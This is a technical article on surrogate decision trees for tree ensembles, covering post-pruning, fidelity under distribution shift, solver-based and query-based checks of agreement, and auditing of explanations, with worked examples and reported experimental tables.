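| above 4, at most 7 | at most 6 | 10 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| above 4, at most 7 | above 6 | 10 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
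| above 7 | at most 6 | 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| above 7 | above 6 | 490 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

In both empty cells, trees A and C outvote tree B. This never happens at a training point, so the training data provide no evidence about whether A and C are right when they outvote B.

The ensemble could easily have put these two empty cells in the other class. If the forest's random draw of features had given tree C only x₂, tree C might have split at 6, as tree B does. Trees B and C would then always vote the same way, so the majority would depend on x₂ alone. All 1,000 training points would keep their class, but both empty cells would switch.

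*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows the same problem in a simulation with a trained forest. The two features were strongly correlated, with the points close to a diagonal line, but the true target depended only on the first feature. The forest reproduced this pattern only within the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape containing all the points. Outside the hull, its predictions departed from the true pattern, probably because some trees had used the second feature in place of the first.

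### Removing splits that no training case needs

An exact tree has to reproduce the ensemble's predictions everywhere, including regions with no training data. The post-pruning of Vidal and colleagues removes the splits needed only for those regions. Starting at the bottom of the tree, it checks whether each split has at least one training case on each side. If one side has none, it deletes the split and keeps the other branch. Each training case still reaches a leaf with the same class, so the pruned tree agrees with the ensemble on all the training data.

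The shallowest exact tree for the running example splits x₂ at 6, then splits x₁ at 7 on the lower side and at 4 on the upper side. All 500 training points on the lower side have x₁ at most 7, and all 500 on the upper side have x₁ above 4. Post-pruning therefore deletes both splits on x₁, leaving a single-split tree that predicts class 0 if x₂ is at most 6 and class 1 otherwise.

This tree agrees with the ensemble on all 1,000 points but disagrees with it in both empty cells. These cover 16% and 18% of the square, so the tree agrees with the ensemble on only 66% of inputs drawn uniformly. It also has no split on x₁, the only feature that two of the ensemble's three trees use. A reader might conclude that x₁ has no effect, although a single split on x₁ would have matched 99% of the training points.

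Whether the tree stays exact after post-pruning depends on which exact tree the analyst starts with. The deeper exact tree described earlier splits x₁ at 4, then x₁ at 7, then x₂ at 6. Each split has training points on both sides, so post-pruning removes nothing and the tree remains exact. Both trees had four leaves before pruning, so the analyst could not have told from their size that one would lose its guarantee.

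### How much post-pruning removes

Vidal and colleagues post-pruned the exact minimum-depth trees for their six data sets. The table shows averages over ten forests per data set.

| Data set | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the exact tree | Leaves after post-pruning | Forest accuracy | Accuracy after post-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 35.9 | 95.3% | 94.6% |
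| COMPAS | 46.7 | 119.9 | 31.2 | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| FICO | 47.3 | 71.3 | 15.8 | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| HTRU2 | 42.6 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Pima diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 79.0 | 74.6% | 75.0% |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 21.5 | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Average | 51.2 | 567.0 | 32.8 | 80.4% | 80.3% |

The average tree shrank from 567 leaves to 33, fewer than the forest has. The breast cancer trees shrank most, from 2,279 leaves to 36. Each came from a forest trained on about 615 cases, so before shrinking, it must have had more than 1,600 leaves with no training cases in them.

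These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of pruning, because the exact trees with the fewest leaves averaged 227. For HTRU2, those trees averaged 11.9 leaves and the pruned trees 13.2, so pruning lost the guarantee and still produced larger trees. Pruning did make the trees smaller for breast cancer, where even the smallest exact trees averaged 890 leaves.

### What the accuracy figures leave open

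Accuracy barely changed, and Vidal and colleagues concluded that pruning simplifies the trees without harming their predictions. But they did not report how often the pruned trees agreed with the forests on test cases, and we can't work that out from accuracy alone. On COMPAS, each model was right 66% of the time. If each had been right on every case the other got wrong, they would have disagreed on 68% of the test set. The true figure is probably far lower, because the models can differ only on test cases that would have entered a deleted branch, but we can't tell from the accuracy figures how many did.

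The pruned trees and the forests must have disagreed on at least 0.7% of the breast cancer test cases (about five of 683) and 0.4% of the diabetes test cases (about three of 768) to produce the change in accuracy. These were real cases from the same data sets, and they landed in branches that no training case had reached. The forests' predictions in such branches were slightly better than the pruned trees' on one data set and slightly worse on the other.

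A fidelity score on the test cases would have been easy to compute, but it would have measured how often the tree matches the ensemble only on cases from the original source. A bank that opens branches in another country, or a hospital that starts admitting younger patients, needs to know whether the two still match when the inputs change.

### Fidelity under a new distribution

A surrogate that splits only at the ensemble's thresholds agrees or disagrees with it on each cell as a whole. Write Q(c) for the probability that a new input falls in cell c. The rate of disagreement on new inputs is then

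Σ Q(c), summed over the cells where T(c) ≠ F(c).

If the surrogate has thresholds of its own, they have to be added to the grid first, so that both models are constant in every cell. For the one-split tree on x₂, the only terms in the sum are the probabilities of the two empty cells. Several changes to the inputs give very different results:

| New inputs | Share in the two empty cells | Fidelity |
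|---|---|---|
| Same as the training points | 0% | 100% |
| Half of all inputs move to the middle cells | 0% | 100% |
| 5% of inputs move to the empty cells | 5% | 95% |
| Uniform over the square | 34% | 66% |
| x₁ and x₂ become independent | 49% | 51% |

A large shift can be harmless if the inputs move to cells where the models agree. Fidelity can never fall by more than the share of inputs that move, but it falls by the full 5 points when 5% of inputs move into the empty cells, where the models disagree. Suppose the analyst had tested the tree on 1,000 fresh inputs from the old source and found no disagreement. That test would have put an upper limit of 0.3% on the disagreement rate, and the actual rate after the shift is more than 16 times that.

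Fidelity is lowest in the last row of the table, although neither feature's own distribution changes. As before, x₁ is at most 4 in 49% of cases and x₂ is above 6 in 50%, but the two no longer rise together, so 24.5% of inputs now fall in each previously empty cell. A bank that monitored each feature separately would see no change while fidelity fell to about the level of a coin toss. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives a simpler case. If two features are perfectly correlated, a surrogate that tests the first has perfect fidelity to a model that tests only the second, until the correlation breaks.

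Disagreement can also mislead someone who uses the surrogate to forecast the original model's decisions. Suppose 5% of inputs move from the cell where both features are low to the cell where only x₁ is high. The ensemble's share of class 1 rises from 50% to 55%, but the tree's share stays at 50%. *ShapShift* (2026) uses surrogate trees to explain such changes. It attributes part of the change to inputs moving between leaves and treats the rest, changes in the model's average prediction within a leaf, as unexplained. Here the whole change is unexplained, because every input that moved stayed in the same leaf. The usual criteria for growing a surrogate tree, such as the Gini index, don't directly minimize this unexplained part.

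### Why the old data give no bound for an empty region

Old test results can sometimes bound the disagreement rate on a new distribution. If no cell becomes more than ten times as likely as before, the rate can grow at most tenfold, so an upper bound of 0.3% becomes 3%. This argument fails if a cell's probability rises from zero, because no multiple of zero is positive.

A better calculation cannot solve this problem. The original ensemble and the variant in which tree C splits on x₂ give the same class wherever the old distribution produces inputs, so any test set from that distribution would look the same for both and give the same bound. But the one-split tree on x₂ is exact for the variant and wrong in both empty cells for the original, so the only bound on disagreement in those cells that is valid for both ensembles is 100%.

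In *RECAST*, Zhao, Krieger and colleagues (2026) reconstruct a model from a fixed collection of its answers, without being able to query it further. Different classifiers can fit the same answers and still have very different decision boundaries. They therefore aim for a low probability of disagreement under a stated distribution rather than trying to recover the boundary itself.

Unlimited data from the old source would not help either. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) proves that, if a surrogate of the chosen type can match the original model perfectly on the data distribution, the surrogate with the lowest loss does so "almost surely", so the two may still differ on a set of inputs with probability zero. If the old source never produces inputs in the two empty cells, the one-split tree meets this standard even though it is wrong on a third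 of the square.

Another common approach is to reweight the old test inputs, weighting each by how much more common inputs like it have become. Suppose each middle cell in the example grows from 1% of inputs to 20%. The ten points in each cell then count 20 times each, so the estimate for 40% of the new inputs depends on just 20 points. Even if the models agree on 20 fresh test points from these cells, the upper limit on disagreement there is 14%. The empty cells have no points to reweight. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that, in general, reweighted estimates can vary widely and reweighting can't be used where the old data do not cover the new.

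In ordinary prediction problems, the relationship between inputs and outcomes may change when the distribution of inputs changes. A surrogate avoids this problem because the original model is a fixed function. But Ben David, Lu and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, without further assumptions, a stable relationship is not enough to ensure accurate predictions on the new inputs. They also found pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, where reweighting that data greatly improves learning in one task and badly damages it in the other.

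An analyst who can still query the original model can invent inputs where data are sparse and use the ensemble to label them, which a forecaster of real outcomes cannot do. In the running example, querying (3, 8) and (8, 3) would expose both errors. In a real ensemble, it is hard to know which of the billions of empty cells to query.

### Measured losses on shifted data

Lakkaraju and colleagues measured how much fidelity surrogates can lose under real shifts in the data. They used records of 31,000 defendants from two state courts, 19,000 students from two school districts and 22,000 patients from two Californian counties. For each data set, they built surrogates on one of the two groups and measured fidelity on both.

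The original models included random forests and boosted ensembles of 100 trees each. Lakkaraju and colleagues compared their surrogate method, ROPE, with MUSE, an existing one that produces sets of if-then rules. ROPE looks for the surrogate with the highest fidelity under the worst of a range of small shifts in the data. For each training case, the rule-based version of ROPE makes several small random changes to the features. If any change leads the original model to predict a different class from the rule's, the case counts as a disagreement, so a rule has to hold near the data points as well as at them.

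The results for random forests were:

| Data set | MUSE, original group | MUSE, other group | ROPE, original group | ROPE, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 72% | 58% | 65% | 64% |
| School | 65% | 55% | 63% | 62% |
| Health | 74% | 64% | 70% | 69% |

MUSE's fidelity fell by 10 to 14 percentage points on the new group, while ROPE's fell by about one. On all three data sets, MUSE was more faithful than ROPE on the original group but less faithful on the new one. The same was true for boosted trees, so an analyst who chose between these surrogates by their fidelity on the original group would have picked the less faithful one for the new group every time.

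The experiment probably overstates the effect of the shift. The figures for the original group come from the data used to build the surrogates, so part of MUSE's loss may be ordinary overfitting. A held-out sample from the original group would have separated overfitting from the effect of the shift. The surrogates were also rule sets, and their fidelity was modest even before the shift. ROPE protects only against small changes to a few features, so its protection would not necessarily extend to a distant empty cell.

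A shift away from the training data does not always make a surrogate less accurate. Eshbaugh found that a linear surrogate of a neural network trained on middle-income Californian housing data kept its R² of about 0.65 in the highest-income tenth, although it fell to 0.29 in the lowest.

Statistical guarantees can fail in the same way as fidelity scores. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026) examines a model that imitates microfluidics experiments rather than another model. The model's prediction intervals should have contained 90% of new measurements but contained only 55% of 64 measurements from other research groups. No statistic based on the inputs alone could identify which measurements the model would fail on.

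### Whether the empty cells matter

Many empty cells can reasonably be ignored, some because they describe impossible cases. Vidal and colleagues give the example of a pregnant male patient. Converting categories into yes-or-no features creates many more impossible cells. A category with five values becomes five features with 2⁵ = 32 combinations, of which only five can occur. An exact tree still has to match the forest on the other 27, even though a doctor gains nothing from reading the branches that cover them.

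Even where an input is possible, the ensemble's prediction may depend on which features happened to be drawn at random during training. This doesn't always distort explanations much. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) studies importance measures that shuffle a feature's values, which can create unrealistic inputs. In its comparison, these inputs affected the results for a random forest much less than those for other models. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* had found that forests exaggerate the importance of correlated features because of such inputs, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the data.

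A cell can also be empty just because the training set was small. If a combination of symptoms occurs in one patient in 2,000, a training set of 1,000 patients has a 61% chance of containing no such patient. The hospital will eventually see one, and the forest will make a prediction for that patient whether or not the training data support it.

Whether the surrogate should copy the forest's prediction where there are no data depends on what the surrogate is for. If it will replace the forest, there's little reason to preserve an arbitrary prediction. It may be better to mark the branch as having no data and, in a medical model, refer the patient to a doctor. But if the forest stays in use, its arbitrary predictions still affect people, and an auditor needs a surrogate that reproduces them. Post-pruning undermines such an audit because it removes the branches where the forest's decisions are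 hardest to defend.

Counterfactual explanations make empty cells important even if no real input ever falls in them. Such an explanation describes the smallest change to an input that would alter the decision. Suppose class 1 means that the lender approves a loan, and an applicant at (3, 5) wants to know how to get one. According to the one-split tree, raising x₂ above 6 is enough. But an applicant who did that would move into an empty cell, where the ensemble still predicts refusal because x₁ is at most 4.

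One remedy is to recommend only changes that lead to realistic inputs. Vidal and Ferry describe a way to do this for tree ensembles using an isolation forest, a set of trees that identifies outliers. In the running example, if both empty cells were excluded, the recommendation would be to raise x₁ above 4 as well as x₂ above 6, and the ensemble would approve an applicant who did both. Some recent methods for shrinking ensembles limit their guarantee in the same way, requiring agreement only where real inputs are likely to fall.

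## Checking agreement beyond the test set

A test set can't reveal disagreements between the surrogate and the ensemble in regions of the input space that contain none of its inputs. An analyst who has the ensemble's trees can use a solver to search the whole input space and either find an input on which the two models disagree or prove that there is none. An analyst who can only send inputs and read the predictions, as with many commercial models, can look for disagreements but usually can't prove that none remain.

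### Searching the trees for a disagreement

A large ensemble has too many cells to check one at a time, but a solver doesn't have to visit them all. Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, write the search as a list of constraints on an unknown input:

- Every leaf in the ensemble and in the surrogate has a variable, which is 1 if the input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. Each tree has exactly one leaf with the value 1.
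- If a leaf's variable is 1, the input meets every condition on the path to that leaf. This prevents the solver from combining leaves that no single input could reach.
- The ensemble's votes favour one class and the surrogate's votes favour another.

Any input that meets all the constraints is a separating point. If no input meets them, the two models never disagree in that way. The solver runs one search for each ordered pair of classes, so a two-class model needs two searches.

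In the running example, post-pruning left a tree with one split, which predicts class 1 if x₂ is above 6. The search has eight leaf variables, two for each of the ensemble's three trees and two for the surrogate. Suppose the solver looks for an input that the ensemble puts in class 1 and the surrogate puts in class 0. The surrogate predicts class 0 only if x₂ is at most 6, and tree B then votes for class 0 too. Trees A and C must therefore both vote for class 1, which requires x₁ to be above 7. The point (8, 5) meets both conditions, so the surrogate does not match the ensemble exactly. The search for the opposite disagreement finds inputs with x₁ at most 4 and x₂ above 6, such as (3, 8).

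The same reasoning can prove agreement. The shallowest exact tree predicts class 0 at two leaves. At one, x₁ is at most 7 and x₂ is at most 6, so trees B and C vote for class 0. At the other, x₁ is at most 4, so trees A and C vote for class 0. The ensemble therefore predicts class 0 at both leaves, and a similar argument covers the two leaves for class 1. In a large ensemble, such deductions aren't enough, so the solver has to try a leaf, follow the consequences and backtrack if they contradict each other. This can take exponential time, as the hardness proof for exact trees implies.

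An analyst can also check one leaf of the surrogate at a time by adding the conditions on its path to the constraints. In the tree that splits only at x₁ = 7, the leaf for x₁ above 7 predicts class 1. Trees A and C always vote for class 1 there, so the solver finds no disagreement, which proves the rule for every input it covers. In the other leaf, the surrogate and the ensemble disagree at (5, 8). An applicant covered by the proved rule can still rely on it, even though the surrogate doesn't match the ensemble everywhere. For models that predict numbers, the analyst can require the outputs to differ by more than a chosen tolerance instead of requiring different classes.

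### Comparing two single trees

If both models are single trees, comparing their leaves in pairs is enough, and no solver is needed. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) prove in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* that this kind of polynomial-time check can replace an earlier method by McTavish and colleagues. The earlier method rewrote each tree as a shortest possible logical formula, which could take exponential time.

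The comparison is useful after post-pruning, because the analyst already has both the exact tree and the pruned one. For the breast cancer forests of Vidal and colleagues, the exact trees averaged 2,279 leaves and the pruned ones 36, so a comparison involves only about 82,000 pairs of leaves. It would list every region where pruning changed the prediction, which the accuracy figures could not show.

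### Pruning an ensemble without changing its predictions

*Free Lunch in the Forest* (Emine, Forel and colleagues, 2024) uses the search for separating points to shrink ensembles. The method keeps only some of the trees and gives them new weights, and it guarantees that the smaller ensemble predicts the same class as the original on every possible input. The same check works when the surrogate is a single tree.

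Every possible input puts a condition on the weights, which makes too many conditions to write down. The method starts with a few and adds more as it needs them:

1. Take a list of inputs, such as the training data, and find weights that give each input its original class while using as few trees as possible.
2. Search the whole input space for a separating point.
3. If there is one, add it to the list and return to step 1. If there is none, stop.

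For each input on the list, the weighted score of the original class must exceed that of any other class by at least 1. The margin of 1 is arbitrary, since multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change any prediction.

We can run this loop by hand on the example's 1,000 training points to find the weights a, b and c of trees A, B and C with the smallest sum. The ten points with x₁ between 4 and 7 and x₂ at most 6 belong to class 0, and only tree A votes against that class, so b + c − a ≥ 1. The ten points just above them belong to class 1, and only tree C votes against that class, so a + b − c ≥ 1. Adding these two conditions gives b ≥ 1. The solution with the smallest sum is therefore b = 1 and a = c = 0, which also gives the other 980 points their original class. Only tree B remains, and it is the same one-split tree that post-pruning produced.

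The search in step 2 then finds (8, 5), where trees A and C outvote tree B, which adds the condition a + c − b ≥ 1. Adding the three conditions in pairs shows that every weight must be at least 1, so no tree in the example can be removed. The minimal solution gives all three trees a weight of 1, which is the original ensemble, so the next search finds nothing and the loop ends.

Minimising the number of trees is harder than minimising the sum of their weights, but minimising the sum tends to give similar results because it sets many weights to zero. On boosted ensembles of 50 trees, Emine and colleagues got the same number of trees either way on ten of eleven data sets, and one extra tree on the other. For a data set of radar signals, minimising the sum took about two minutes instead of 75.

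The loop always ends, because the trees have a finite number of leaf combinations and each new separating point comes from a combination that is not yet on the list. There are at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations for 1,000 trees, but fewer than 200 searches were enough in every experiment. The table gives averages over the eleven data sets for AdaBoost ensembles. Its last column shows the best result among three earlier methods, which pruned to the same size but did not check for separating points.

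| Original trees | Trees after pruning | Test agreement without the check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 | 87.6% |
| 200 | 40 | 87.3% |
| 500 | 61 | 86.4% |
| 1,000 | 79 | 85.7% |

The check guarantees 100% agreement. Without it, even the best of the three methods changed the prediction for about one test case in eight, and accuracy fell by four to five percentage points. Those methods chose trees for accuracy or diversity, so their lower agreement with the ensemble isn't surprising.

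The method removes a smaller share of the trees when they are deeper. In random forests of 200 trees, about 20% of the trees remained after pruning when each had a single split, but 59% remained when they were three levels deep. Pruning ensembles of 1,000 trees also took more than seven hours on some data sets.

### Leaving out narrow votes and unlikely inputs

Akkerman and colleagues shrink ensembles further by adding new trees before they prune. They train each new tree on the list of inputs, giving the most weight to those that are hardest to keep in their original class with the current ensemble. They keep the new tree if it lowers the smallest possible sum of tree weights. Because they grow these trees with a fast greedy algorithm, the final ensemble may not be the smallest possible, but the search for separating points still guarantees agreement.

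PACE also stops at the first separating point it finds, while the search by Emine and colleagues looks for the largest disagreement. This made PACE up to 37 times faster in the least favourable setting for random forests, and the speedup was usually much larger. For forests of 200 trees with five or seven levels, PACE finished within 20 hours on ten of eleven data sets, but both methods did so on only five.

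The largest reductions came from limiting where the smaller ensemble has to agree with the original. One limit is a confidence margin, η. The two ensembles are allowed to disagree on an input if the original's weighted score for its predicted class is within η of its score for at least one other class. With two classes, weights that add up to 1 and trees that each cast a full vote, a margin of 0.1 leaves out every input on which the winning class gets 55% of the weighted vote or less.

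The other limit is on a plausibility score from an isolation forest, whose trees split the data at random until each case is alone or nearly alone. Unusual cases tend to be alone after a few splits, so a long path suggests a typical input. The score is the sum of the path lengths over all the trees, plus an extra amount for leaves that still hold several cases. For example, a leaf at depth 3 with ten cases counts as a depth of about 6.7. Because the isolation forest consists of trees, the solver can represent its leaves in the same way as the ensemble's and require a score of at least δ.

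For a forest of 100 two-level trees on the FICO credit data, full agreement required 58 trees, but a margin of 0.1 reduced this to 3. Nearly all of the 58 trees were therefore needed only to reproduce narrow votes. The plausibility limit reduced the number less. When it excluded about 40% of cases as outliers, pruning alone left 18 trees, and pruning with new trees left 4.

On the COMPAS data, with both limits set at 0.1, a forest of 25 trees shrank to a single new tree with two levels. Such a tree has at most four leaves, so it is easy to read, and it comes with a proof that it agrees with the forest over a stated region. The computation took about ten seconds, but it could take far longer on other data, up to seven and a half hours for a forest of 100 trees on the radar signals.

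Akkerman and colleagues defend the margin on the grounds that equally accurate models often disagree on individual cases. When the ensemble's vote is close, copying it exactly may only preserve an arbitrary choice. As with empty cells, this argument doesn't help an auditor if the large ensemble stays in use. An applicant is still refused when the vote is 51 to 49, and applicants are most likely to contest narrow refusals.

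### What the certificate covers

In the running example, each tree has a third of the weight, so the margin is 1 when all three trees agree and 1/3 when the vote is two to one. Requiring a margin above 0.1 would therefore exclude nothing. Any η of at least 1/3 but less than 1 leaves only the two cells where all three trees agree, the lower left and the upper right. The one-split tree on x₂ is faithful on both cells but not on the whole square, where (8, 5) is a counterexample. The two cells, out of six, cover only 36% of the square but hold 980 of the 1,000 training points.

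This certificate is weaker than it looks, because the one-split tree is tree B. Any tree in an ensemble agrees with the vote wherever the vote is unanimous, so trees A and C would get the same certificate, even though all three give different predictions elsewhere. Lowering the required margin makes the certificate harder to earn, but a reader still needs to know how many real inputs the region excludes, which the number of trees doesn't show. Narrow votes could be common on the FICO data, where the ten-tree forests of Vidal and colleagues were right only about 70% of the time.

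The version of the FICO data in these experiments has 17 yes-or-no features, which allow at most 131,072 possible inputs, and the COMPAS version has 12, which allow at most 4,096. An analyst could therefore run both ensembles on every possible input and list every disagreement outside the certified region. The solver is more valuable for data with many numerical features, where testing every input is not possible.

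In *PINE*, Yajima and Matsui (2026) choose the region so that its coverage is known. They fit a plausibility score on one part of the data and set its threshold on another, a technique called split conformal prediction. If the threshold is set so that at least 95% of new inputs from the same source fall inside the region, the pruned ensemble can disagree with the original on at most 5% of new inputs, all of them outside the region. A test on 1,000 random inputs that finds no disagreements gives a tighter upper limit, 0.3%, but doesn't show where disagreements might be.

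An input can have a high plausibility score even with no training cases nearby. An isolation forest measures how quickly random splits separate an input from the data, so an empty cell next to crowded ones may still count as plausible. If the region includes such a cell, the certificate covers it too, which makes the surrogate harder to shrink but doesn't harm an audit. The risk for an auditor is that the region excludes a rare but real kind of applicant.

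Like an exact tree, a pruned ensemble reproduces only the original's predicted class, not its vote shares. Emine and colleagues show a FICO ensemble in which a tree from late in training had little weight before pruning and a large weight afterwards.

Finally, solvers work with limited precision. Emine and colleagues require the original ensemble's winning class to lead by at least a tiny amount, and Akkerman and colleagues round weights to nine decimal places, so a certificate may not hold when classes nearly tie. Akkerman and colleagues, like Vidal and colleagues, also sort numerical features into ten bins before training, so their certificates cover only models trained on the binned data.

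### When the model only answers queries

Without access to the trees, an analyst doesn't know where the original model's thresholds are, so queries can prove agreement only if they cover every possible input. This is feasible for the 4,096 inputs of the COMPAS data, but not for a model with several numerical features. However many points the analyst tries, another model could match the original at all of them and differ from it in a small box between them.

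Well-chosen queries are much better at finding disagreements. More inputs from the same source as the test set would mostly land in cells that the test set already covers. The analyst can reach other cells by combining features from different real cases. In the running example, taking x₁ from one training point and x₂ from another produces a disagreement with the one-split tree 49% of the time, so the analyst needs about two queries on average to refute it.

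An analyst can also locate the model's thresholds by repeated halving. The original model puts (3, 8) in class 0 and (8, 8) in class 1, so its prediction changes somewhere between them. Querying the midpoint shows which half contains the change, and ten such queries locate the threshold at x₁ = 4 to within 0.005. Repeating the search at x₂ = 2 gives a threshold at x₁ = 7. The two thresholds show that x₁ matters and that its effect depends on x₂, which the one-split tree misses because it splits only on x₂. If the prediction changed several times along the line, halving would find only one of the changes.

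These methods work less well on disagreements that depend on many features at once. Suppose the models disagree only when 20 yes-or-no features have one particular combination of values. A random combination matches it about once in a million tries, so an analyst would need about three million random queries for a 95% chance of finding it. Changing one feature at a time doesn't show whether the search is getting closer, because the models agree until all 20 features match.

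### How many decisions an outside auditor needs

An auditor who can't choose the queries has an even harder task. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider a regulator or a group of job applicants who pool the decisions and explanations a company has given them. Each explanation consists of a region around one applicant's data and a simple rule that is supposed to match the company's model inside that region. The company could make up flattering explanations, so the auditor wants to estimate what share of the rules are wrong for more than a fraction γ of the people in their regions.

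To check a rule, the auditor needs the decisions of other people who fall inside its region. Let λ be the probability that a random person falls in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of decisions has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, whatever method the auditor uses. With too few, there are models with noticeably different shares of bad explanations that the auditor can't tell apart. They also give a method that succeeds with about

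1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

decisions, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the errors that the auditor will accept in γ and in the estimated share. If λ is 0.01 and γ and ε₁ are both 0.1, the second term is already a million.

The regions can be extremely small when there are many features. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres in d dimensions, with the middle sphere in one class and the other two in the opposite class. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear rule that applies within a ball around the point either is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball or applies to a ball with probability at most 3^(1−d). In ten dimensions this limit is one in 19,683, so at most about 51 of a million decisions would be expected to fall in the ball. In 25 dimensions it is about one in 280 billion.

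A surrogate tree gives similar explanations, since each leaf is a box with a single class. The proof that the number of decisions must grow also applies to boxes, but a readable tree has few leaves, so most of them contain a substantial share of the inputs. If the smallest leaf receives 1% of applicants, about 5,900 random decisions will include the 59 in that leaf required by the earlier calculation. A single tree for everyone is therefore much easier to audit than a separate explanation for each applicant.

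The proof assumes that the auditor sees only random cases. An auditor with direct access to the model could query it any number of times within a small region, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need some form of greater access. They also consider passing their audit necessary but not sufficient for trust, because explanations can match a model's decisions and still mislead people.

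### An audit with planted flaws

Liu and Yang show what an auditor with unlimited queries can find in practice. They built 32 models from the records of the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. Eight of these were clean models, one for each combination of four kinds of model and two outcomes. The outcomes were death within six months and death or dependency at six months, both predicted from 25 clinical variables. Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each clean model. One predicted too low a risk for a subgroup of patients, one reversed the effect of a risk factor, and one had an abrupt step in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke.

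The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could run code that sent invented patients to a model and returned the predicted log-odds. It had no access to patient records or the model's internal structure. Its instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for but did not identify the flawed models. It audited each model three times, and a typical audit took 16 minutes and 12 rounds of code. Each audit produced a surrogate and lists of problems and unexpected relationships.

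The surrogates were formulas made up of linear terms, terms that begin at a threshold, and products of two features. The table compares them with those an analyst fitted.

| Original model | R², language model | R², analyst | Problems reported per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 1.5 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 22.5 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 19.0 |
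| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 4.1 |
| All | 0.976 | 0.959 | 11.8 |

The language model's surrogates were closer to the originals than the analyst's, but they were much longer, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42. A doctor could not take in 128 terms at a glance. Access to the internal weights made little difference. For the two clean neural networks, R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them.

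The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits and listed it first in 68 of them. All three misses were on the same logistic regression, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder. This was the smallest of the reversed effects, although it changed the predictions for 18% of patients. All three audits of one boosted-tree model found a reversed effect of unconsciousness, which changed the predictions for only 1% of patients, but by a large amount. A random sample of 100 patients would contain about one such case, but an auditor that can invent patients can make as many of them unconscious as it needs.

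A program that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws using queries alone. To find subgroups, it started with single conditions, such as an age above a threshold, and added up to two more if they widened the gap in predicted risk. The comparison favours the program, because Liu and Yang knew what kinds of flaw to expect and gave it a list of established risk factors, while the language model had to produce its own. But the language model also had information on the three kinds of flaw, and most of the flaws were large, so the results do not show how often either method would find small flaws or kinds of flaw that nobody had anticipated.

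The language model also reported many things that were not serious problems. Across all audits it listed 1,132 problems, and a program could check 1,089 of them against the models. Of these, 655 (60%) failed the check that Liu and Yang had set in advance; they had expected 10%. The check looked at a model's average behaviour and required a step or a subgroup's departure to be at least 0.25 in log-odds. Examining the failures afterwards, they found that 412 described real but smaller effects and another 79 were true for at least 5% of patients. They could not find the remaining 164, or 15% of all checkable reports, in the models.

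Most of the reports concerned steps, which helps explain why the two kinds of boosted model had so many reports. Their predictions change in steps by design, so an auditor who looks for steps will always find some. Even for the clean models, 21 of 24 audits listed at least one problem, and in 11 of them the first problem listed was not in the model. A hospital that received such a list would have to check each item, but it could do so automatically with further queries, without knowing what happened to any patient.

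Checking the unexpected relationships requires patient outcomes. The language model found 601 relationships in the clean models beyond the established risk factors, but only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of features. Liu and Yang then removed the relationships that did not hold in the training data. Of the rest, 33% held in later patients, about the same as the 30% for relationships from an ordinary regression analysis. Much of what the models contained beyond the established risk factors was therefore probably noise from the training data, which a faithful surrogate also reproduces.

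## Reading reasons off a surrogate that predicts well

A surrogate that passes all these checks is good evidence of what the original model will predict. But people usually read a surrogate to learn why the model makes its predictions. A doctor looks at the first split to see which symptom matters most, and a rejected applicant looks at a path to see what to change. Close agreement doesn't guarantee that either will draw the right conclusion about the model. Several surrogates can agree with the model almost equally well but differ in the reasons people would read from them, and even a tree that reproduces every prediction of an ensemble leaves out part of how the ensemble reaches them.

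### Three trees and two explanations

In the running example, post-pruning left a tree with one split on x₂, which agrees with the ensemble on all 1,000 training points. Two other trees, which split only on x₁, one at 7 and the other at 4, each agree on 990. An ordinary test set may not distinguish the three. On 100 fresh inputs from the same source, each x₁ tree has a 37% chance of matching the ensemble on every input, and both do so with a 13% chance. Yet a reader would conclude from the first tree that only x₂ matters, and from either of the others that only x₁ matters.

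We can check these conclusions by working out, for each training point, whether changing one input alone could change the ensemble's class. Changing x₁ alone can change the class for every point, but changing x₂ alone can do so only for the 20 points where x₁ is between 4 and 7, because everywhere else trees A and C agree and outvote tree B.

| Surrogate's only split | Agreement on the training points | Agreement on the uniform square | Points where it is right about changing x₁ alone | Points where it is right about changing x₂ alone |
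|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ above 6 | 1,000 | 66% | 0 | 20 |
| x₁ above 7 | 990 | 88% | 1,000 | 980 |
| x₁ above 4 | 990 | 82% | 1,000 | 980 |

The tree with perfect fidelity on the data is the worst guide to what would change the ensemble's decision. The x₁ trees are also imperfect because each has only one of the ensemble's two thresholds on x₁. In the tree that splits at 4, raising x₁ to 5 changes the class of the point (2, 3), but in the ensemble x₁ must exceed 7.

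The x₂ tree looks better if only realistic inputs count. Moving (2, 3) to (8, 3) changes the class, but the new point falls in a cell with no training points. If we allow only moves that end in a cell with data, changing x₁ alone never changes the class, while changing x₂ alone still does for the 20 middle points. So which input is "the reason" depends on which changes the reader considers. A lender who wants to know what would happen if one applicant's x₁ rose and nothing else changed needs to include the empty cells.

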